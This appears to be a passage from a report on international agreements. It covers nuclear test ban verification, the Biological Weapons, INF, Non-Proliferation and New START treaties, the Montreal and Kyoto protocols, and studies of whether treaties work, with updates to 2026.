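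A test ban was easier than the Baruch Plan in that *b* was long. Each side already had many weapons, so a few secret tests would not have decided a war. The remaining problem was *s*. Aircraft far away can collect the radioactive debris from atmospheric tests, which is how the United States had learned of the Soviet bomb in 1949. But on the instruments of the time, the shock waves from an underground test could look like those of a small earthquake, so American officials wanted to send inspectors to suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders saw this as spying, and they had some reason to, because American U-2 planes had been photographing their territory since 1956.

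The offers below come from Time's *world test ban chronology* (1963) and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the State Department's published records.

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
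| July 1963 | | 0 |

The United States and the Soviet Union also argued over the inspection figures for December 1962. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean believed he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviet side believed he had offered two to four. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to accept the supposed offer, President John F. Kennedy replied that the United States had not made it.

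The deadlock was over only four visits a year, but those visits affected the chance of catching a secret test. If seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests, inspectors choosing tremors at random would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test in three visits, 31% in seven and 68% in 20. Real inspectors would do better, because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. Even a 14% risk might have deterred a government that dreaded exposure. But neither argument was enough to assure the US Senate, whose consent the treaty needed, that three visits would catch a cheat.

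While diplomats were still negotiating, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause held for almost three years. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming, and began a large series of tests within days. The United States resumed underground tests that September but did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the announcement. The informal pause had let the Soviet Union prepare in secret while American test teams stood idle. The United States still kept its lead, which is why both governments could risk trying again.

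### The missile crisis and a smaller treaty

In October 1962 American planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for several days the two powers were closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Kennedy later put the chance of war at one in three or higher. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

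In the letters that ended the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote that they wanted progress on arms control. Their governments agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963, which needed no checking because each side could tell whether the line worked. The test ban took longer because the crisis had not changed what inspectors could see or what they might spy on. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Khrushchev compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon.

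In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed avoiding the problem by banning only atmospheric tests, with no inspections. Khrushchev rejected the proposal. But on 2 July 1963 he said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the remaining steps went very quickly.

| Date in 1963 | Event | Days since talks opened |
|---|---|---|
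| 15 July | Negotiators meet in Moscow | 0 |
| 25 July | They initial the text | 10 |
| 5 August | Foreign ministers sign it | 21 |
| 24 September | The US Senate consents by 80 votes to 19 | 71 |
| 10 October | The treaty enters into force | 87 |

The negotiators worked from a draft written in August 1962. They settled its main disputed points on the third day with a trade: the United States gave up an exception for peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a clause allowing withdrawal. Each side also dropped a larger demand that could have ended the talks. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, stopped pressing for a promise not to spread nuclear weapons.

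Fear after the Cuban missile crisis was probably a large part of why the two powers signed the treaty, but other things had also changed since 1961. Both had just finished big test series, part of the record 178 tests that the nuclear states carried out in 1962, and so had less to gain from more tests above ground. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty and had not yet tested a bomb. Even a warning as frightening as the missile crisis did not lead the two governments to agree on any inspections, and they signed only the part of the ban that they could check without them.

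The Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced fallout, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising them a vigorous underground programme, and the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped weapons development by making underground tests routine. With the most visible harm gone, the public lost interest in a full ban. Governments did not finish the text of one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

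The two powers were also lenient with each other. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, possibly in breach of the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) describes a quiet understanding that spared both governments public criticism. Ignoring small breaches may help preserve a treaty when each party values it more than perfect compliance, but would be reckless if a single breach could cause the catastrophe.

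### Biological weapons and the price of leaving out inspectors

Governments can also save time by signing a treaty without any means of checking compliance, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones in 1968 and published a draft in July 1969. That November President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable on a battlefield and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons together, but dropped this condition in March 1971. By August the United States and the Soviet Union had presented identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

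The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and soon afterwards set up a large secret organisation, Biopreparat, which worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox under cover of civilian research. It and related military institutes employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned the size of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, so *s* for this breach was well over a decade.

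Inspections might not have caught it much sooner. A weapons laboratory can be small, and it uses much the same equipment as a vaccine plant. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought visits would expose company secrets without finding cheats. The convention may still have done some good by allowing many countries to give up a weapon they did not much want and by making open possession a disgrace. But compliance by nearly everybody would not be enough against an engineered pathogen that could spread round the world.

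Some bans have held without inspectors. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre notes that the main enemies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, though Germany and Japan did use it against people who could not retaliate in kind. In his view, fear of retaliation restrains governments more than treaties do. He adds, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that simple rules last best, because "no gas" avoids the endless questions that "some gas" raises. Both points are persuasive about using a weapon, since soldiers notice at once when an enemy uses gas. They are much less reassuring about developing one in secret, and retaliation would not remedy harm that is already worldwide.

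### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went to the other extreme. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force the following June. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

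For 13 years, inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice. Each side also stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans installed equipment there to look inside sealed railway cars. The ban was total, which made the inspectors' work easier because a single missile anywhere was proof of a breach. Under a limit of 200, they would have had to count every missile.

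Talks had begun in November 1981, and Soviet negotiators walked out two years later. Progress came after Gorbachev, who was far less attached to secrecy than his predecessors, took power in 1985. Once he agreed in February 1987 to settle these missiles separately from other weapons, negotiators had a text ready to sign, including inspection rules, in just over nine months. His willingness to accept inspections embarrassed Washington, which had demanded visits to almost any suspicious site. American agencies and companies realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right, and the US government reduced its demands.

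Negotiators can therefore write detailed inspection rules in less than a year. They could not have done so 25 years earlier, because no Soviet leader would have let the inspectors in, and nobody can plan when a leader will change. The inspections ended as scheduled in 2001, although the ban had no end date. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

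### The bargain over who may have the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has more members than any other nuclear agreement, and it rests on an unequal exchange. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. All other members promised never to get the bomb and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the idea with allies in December 1962. Governments signed the treaty in July 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970.

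Kennedy warned in 1960 that as many as 20 countries might be able to build a bomb by the end of 1964. According to BlueDot Impact, nine countries had one as of 2023, and only three of those had acquired it after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. The treaty was not the only cause. Alliances gave Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and sanctions, sabotage and air strikes stopped or delayed other countries. It also helped that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread, since neither gained when a third country armed itself.

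The next table compares the main agreements with New START, the last one the United States and Russia made. Each count runs from the first formal proposal or the opening of talks to entry into force.

| Agreement | Start | Signature | Entry into force | Months in all | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 101 | Observation from afar |
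| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1962 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 87 | Inspectors, for states without the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 68 | None |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 79 | Inspectors |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 22 | Inspectors and data exchange |

Only New START would have fitted into a five-year window, and its negotiators took much of their text and many of their inspection methods from an earlier treaty that had just expired. The totals overstate how long the work took, because for years at a time one government or the other did not want a deal. Leaving out inspection did not reliably save time. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, took longer than New START both to negotiate and to enter into force, and it took three years after signature to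 get enough ratifications.

### Nuclear limits in 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments extended it once, in 2021, for the five years its terms allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

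The checking had failed long before the limits lapsed. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending the required data. Both countries said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and for three years neither seems to have greatly exceeded them. Each could still use satellites to count the other's missile silos and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile.

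In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept. He called New START a bad deal and wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses because the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. Russia says that if China's forces count, so should Britain's and France's. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they would require a deal among five countries instead of two. Equal limits would also be hard to design, since a ceiling low enough to restrain China would force the United States and Russia to scrap most of their warheads.

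The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review it, and for the third time in a row they could not agree on a closing document. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main dispute was over Iran. The United States wanted the text to state that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. Iran objected, and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that had been under international safeguards. By then, the drafters had weakened much of the rest of the text. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

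The treaty still legally binds its 191 parties despite the missing document. The loss of access in Iran is more serious. WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) notes that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that American planes bombed in June 2025. Other governments now know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the attacks, and a country considering inspections may wonder whether a list of its facilities could be used to choose targets.

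Nuclear agreements in general have been in decline for a long time. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight at all. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The team did this work in a two-day research event, and its count gives minor pacts the same weight as major ones, but the trend fits the history of the major treaties. Wan and colleagues conclude that strong verification needs mutual trust at a moment of great mutual danger. Danger seems to explain more than trust does. Reagan's government asked for inspectors at Votkinsk because it did not trust the Soviet Union.

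How a treaty ends also affects how long restraint lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed older treaties for lessons about limits on AI. None named a condition, such as the end of the danger, that would end the whole agreement. Most let a single country leave, usually after a few months' notice. New START had a fixed end date, so its limits lapsed at a time chosen in 2010, regardless of the danger in 2026. An end date makes a treaty easier to sign, for the reasons Fearon gave, but the parties then need a new agreement when they may be on worse terms. A treaty without an end date can still collapse, as the INF Treaty did, but a country has to take the blame for leaving.

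New START lasted 15 years, and nothing has replaced it. A treaty of that length would be long enough for a danger that will pass within a few years, but the danger from nuclear weapons will last longer. On 28 September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a successor should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and mentioned no treaty talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). If talks began in January 2027 and went as quickly as those on New START, binding limits would return in November 2028. However,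 the New START talks had only two parties, and inspectors had been at work until a few months before the treaty was signed.

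## Making it worthwhile for each country to comply

A government that breaks an arms agreement can expect its rival to start building weapons again. Pollution agreements have no such threat, because a country that retaliates by polluting more mostly hurts itself. Negotiators therefore have to change what each country gains or loses by complying. They managed this for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but so far not for greenhouse gases, although reducing either is a summed-effort task in which a cut anywhere helps everyone.

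### From a hypothesis to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

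The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC use would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and to sharing data, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, an "ozone hole" that nobody had predicted.

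| Date | Event | Years since the 1974 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | 10.7 |
| May 1985 | Scientists report the ozone hole | 10.9 |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, which requires a 50% cut in CFCs by the late 1990s | 13.2 |
| January 1989 | The protocol enters into force | 14.5 |
| June 1990 | Parties agree in London to end CFC use by 2000 and to set up a fund | 16.0 |
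| November 1992 | Parties agree in Copenhagen to bring the date forward to 1996 | 18.4 |
| January 1996 | Phase-out date for industrialised countries | 21.5 |
| January 2010 | Phase-out date for developing countries | 35.5 |

The window for action opens at the first credible sign of danger, which in this case was the 1974 hypothesis or, at the latest, the Academy's first report supporting it in 1976. Counted from then, the protocol took 11 to 13 years to agree. People who call it a fast success usually count from the ozone hole paper, which came out 28 months before the Montreal conference. Talks on binding limits took only nine months, from December 1986. But a five-year window starting in 1974 would have closed with little more than a few national bans on spray cans in place.

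A time budget should use the longer count, though the shorter one is still informative. By 1986 diplomats had a convention to build on and years of practice with each other, and scientists had instruments in place. With that preparation, governments could agree on costly limits in less than a year. It is less clear how much the ozone hole hurried them. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had no direct part in the talks because scientists had not yet established its cause. Research flights that tied the hole to chlorine reported their results two weeks after the conference. Still, it is hard to believe that such a frightening discovery had no effect on the ministers who had to approve the deal.

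### What made it pay to join

The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to start cutting under the treaty while most of the market stayed outside it.

Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, starting a year after the protocol entered into force. Later rules covered exports and products such as refrigerators. In the ten-country example, making an effort uses up 10 and returns only 3 to the country that makes it, a net loss of 7. Suppose that members may not trade with non-members in certain goods, and that a country loses 2 for each trading partner it gives up. If six of the other nine countries are members, the tenth loses 12 in trade by staying out. If it joins, it loses 6 in trade with the three outsiders and 7 on the effort, or 13 in all, so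 it stays out. But if seven are members, it loses 14 by staying out and only 11 by joining, so it joins. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest.

The threat of a ban like this has to be credible, but cutting off trade also hurts the country that does it. In the ozone case, members had a reason to carry out the threat because CFC production might otherwise have moved to countries without limits. South Korea exported cars and refrigerators, and the ban seems to have influenced its decision to join in 1992.

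Poorer countries needed time and money as well as a threat. China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but they planned to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households and refused to give up the cheapest coolant at their own expense. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members added the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol, which they did in 1991 and 1992. In the ten-country example, a payment of a little over 7 would persuade a reluctant country to make an effort worth 27 to the other nine. Donors and recipients can both gain from such a payment, but each donor would still prefer the others to make it.

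Because the trade ban and the fund began at about the same time, nobody can say how many countries either would have brought in alone. Trade restrictions and funding also worked together when a country fell behind. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline, the other parties restricted its CFC exports and offered money. Russia closed its last CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

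The 1987 limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, so the rules for changing them mattered a great deal. A two-thirds vote of the parties can tighten limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bind every member without ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both methods in London in June 1990. The tighter limits took effect in a little over eight months, and the amendment took 25. A government with little time could therefore accept a weak first deal more safely if the deal let members tighten its limits by a binding vote. But many governments would hesitate to give other countries that power over their own industry.

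Cheating was possible but hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen since about 2012. Scientists later used data from monitoring stations in Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Exposing the breach took about six years, which was tolerable for damage that builds up over decades but would be far too slow for many sudden dangers.

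### DuPont and the substitutes

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In September 1986, after resisting regulation for years, it called for an international limit on them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in regulation. CFCs earned little profit and many firms could make them, whereas only a few large companies had the expertise to make substitutes. The substitutes would be expensive, so nobody would buy them unless CFCs were banned.

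The dates fit poorly with the crudest version of the story, that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted governments to force customers to buy them. DuPont had identified several promising chemicals in the 1970s, but it cut back its research around 1981, when regulation began to look unlikely, and still had no replacement on the market when governments met in Montreal. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The first commercial plants for the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioning opened around the end of 1990.

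DuPont probably supported limits on CFCs because it expected American regulation anyway, preferred rules that also covered its foreign competitors, and believed it could develop substitutes in time. The prospect of a ban then gave companies a reason to finish developing them. Governments can therefore sometimes restrict a product before a substitute is on sale. But chemists already had good reason to think substitutes were possible, and the Montreal Protocol would have been much riskier without them.

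### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compares observations with models, and its results suggest that the signs of recovery come from these cuts rather than from natural variation.

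The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the cause was an unusually strong ring of polar winds. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

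The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to last into the 2070s. One reason for the delay is that the protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Emissions from this source have grown, and together with space debris they could delay recovery by as much as a decade (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). The protocol's members can still restrict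 these chemicals, and their record of tightening the rules suggests that they might.

Even on the original schedule, the ozone layer would not fully recover until about 80 years after the Montreal conference. Governments prevented a much larger loss of ozone but acted too late to prevent the hole.

### A quick framework and slow limits on carbon

Climate negotiators copied the ozone model of a general convention followed by a protocol with binding limits. Governments began negotiating the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in February 1991 and adopted the text in May 1992, taking less than half as long as they had for the Vienna Convention. The framework set industrialised countries a non-binding goal of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

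| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on the framework | January 1982 to March 1985 (38 months) | February 1991 to May 1992 (15 months) |
| Talks on the first binding limits | December 1986 to September 1987 (9 months) | April 1995 to December 1997 (32 months) |
| Time from adoption of the limits to entry into force | 15 months | 86 months |
| First cuts required | 50% of CFCs by the late 1990s | About 5% of greenhouse gases on average by 2008–2012, in industrialised countries only |

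The binding limits came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. A member that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus another 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a new limit. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would leave and faced no penalty.

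In Copenhagen in December 2009, leaders failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. A small group, including the United States and China, wrote a short accord that invited countries to pledge what they liked, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 built on this approach. Each country sets its own target and must report on it and submit a new one every five years, but the agreement does not oblige any country to meet its target. Paris entered into force in less than 11 months, but almost 26 years after climate talks began, the world still had no enforceable limit on emissions.

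The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from the 1992 UN climate convention. The other parties continued the Paris Agreement and imposed no penalty for leaving, much as one would expect from the ten-country example.

### Where emissions stood in 2026

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report covered in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP no longer thinks countries can avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. On the most ambitious path in the report, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

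That path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. If governments fully kept their national pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15%. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) puts expected warming by 2100 at 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets.

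A year before, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries fully met their pledges. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, report co-author Anne Olhoff said the outlook had worsened because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised their estimates of past emissions upward. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed, but mostly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

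### Why the two efforts came apart

The most important difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols is probably cost. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the costs and benefits of each for the United States. Government analysts in the 1980s estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. Even if no other country cut CFCs, the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits by cutting its own. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated American costs of about $325 billion and benefits of about $12 billion.

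Such figures depend heavily on how analysts value a life and a distant future, but the contrast holds even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. A tenth of the estimated ozone benefit from acting alone is still about $140 billion, against a cost of $21 billion. Multiplying the estimated Kyoto benefit by ten gives only $120 billion, against a cost of $325 billion. The United States therefore had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, while carbon cuts faced the full free-rider problem. The Kyoto figures count only American benefits, so they do not show that the protocol was a bad deal for the world. Later research has also raised estimates of climate damage considerably.

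The number of polluters mattered too, though the number of industries mattered more than the number of countries. The G20 economies produce about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, so a deal among them would cover most of the problem. But carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks and farms, and a coal company cannot easily switch to making solar panels. Most CFCs were made by a handful of chemical companies, which could sell the substitutes to the same customers.

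This also limits what trade restrictions can do. A ban on trade in CFCs and refrigerators affected a small part of each economy, whereas making almost any product emits some carbon. Nevertheless, *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a modelling study, found that small tariffs on all imports from non-members could hold together a large group of countries making substantial emission cuts. The European Union has a narrower policy. Since January 2026, it has applied a carbon charge to imports of a few goods, such as steel and cement, to match what European producers pay. Trading partners call this protectionism, and the credibility of the threat depends on the EU's willingness to risk retaliation.

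Uncertainty about the threshold made groups fail in the experiments and may well weaken climate cooperation too, but it does not explain why cooperation on ozone has been more successful. Negotiators in 1987 succeeded without a known threshold for CFCs. A clear threshold seems most useful when acting would otherwise not be worth the cost to each country.

Delayed harm is also only a partial explanation. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and skin cancer usually develops many years after exposure, so politicians in 1987 could not expect much visible benefit while in office. Voters could at least picture the harm as a disease they might get themselves. Climate policy has early costs and benefits spread over centuries and the whole world, so delay makes a poor ratio of national benefit to cost look even worse.

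If the world had only a few years to act, the harm would come soon, which should give countries more reason to comply. But if the remedy required many industries to give up something profitable, the costs could still resemble Kyoto's more than Montreal's.

### What climate policy has changed

Climate diplomacy has missed targets but may still have reduced expected warming. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, their pledges pointed to about 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.6°C in the 2026 estimate. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in this drop, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Some of the drop comes from better estimation methods and some from technology, so UNEP's claim is hard to test.

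Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year after 2016. If the old rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been roughly 5 billion tonnes higher, about the total for the United States. The pandemic and slower economic growth in China account for some of the slowdown. But according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), policies have also measurably reduced emissions, solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

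National policies probably did more than treaties to make clean energy cheap. Germany began paying generous fixed prices for solar power in 2000, and China later subsidised huge factories. Both had selfish reasons, including jobs and exports, but the lower prices benefited every country. In the ten-country example, if the cost of an effort drops from 10 to 2 and it still returns 3 to the country that makes it, no country gains by free riding and the treaty needs no penalties. CFC substitutes changed countries' incentives in much the same way.

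Critics are right that the climate treaties have not forced countries to do much against their interests, but climate policy has still had a significant effect. Solar power, however, took decades to become cheap. In the face of a sudden danger, governments could speed up a similar change with large purchases, but they cannot count on it happening within a few years.

### Whether treaties work in general

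Two treaties are too few to show what treaties usually achieve. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this with methods from medical research in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty with more than two members. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine. The review covered 53 treaties.

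Because the studies measured everything from trade flows to child labour, the team converted each result to a common scale, its distance from zero relative to its statistical uncertainty, and averaged the results by policy area. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some were associated with worse outcomes. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards.

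Among treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

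That advice fits the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that enforcement provisions appeared in two of the five environmental treaties and in none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. The finding therefore rests on two treaties, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers' published plan, already listed enforcement and policy area among the differences to examine, so they did not pick the comparison after seeing the results.

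A deeper problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. A government may sign because it already intends to do what the treaty requires, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. It may also sign because it has a serious problem, which makes the treaty look useless or even harmful. In *Why the Study of International Law Needs Experiments* (2013), Chilton and Tingley argued that such weaknesses in the data make it very difficult to draw reliable conclusions about cause and effect. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein set off a debate over whether one monetary commitment had changed governments' behaviour or only attracted those already willing to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can do both.

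Trade treaties may also look better partly because trade is easy to measure. Officials record shipments, and researchers can compare pairs of countries that have an agreement with pairs that don't, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened without the nuclear test ban. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that rigorous research is lacking for many treaties, so "no measurable effect" doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect. The result for trade is still plausible, because a country that breaks a trade deal can lose access to a market it values, and its partners can shut it out without much harm to themselves. Poirier notes that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because each partner could retaliate.

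Treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have larger effects than those with hundreds, possibly because small groups start with similar aims or write stricter terms. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier told Nautilus that the negotiations, with their news coverage and contact between governments, might matter more than enforcing the law years later. Governments may also begin adjusting as soon as they expect a rule, as the CFC makers did. If either explanation is right, an emergency agreement could start to work before parliaments approve it. But the same pattern could also appear if the governments that sign early had already decided to act.

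## Producing a remedy and getting it to everyone

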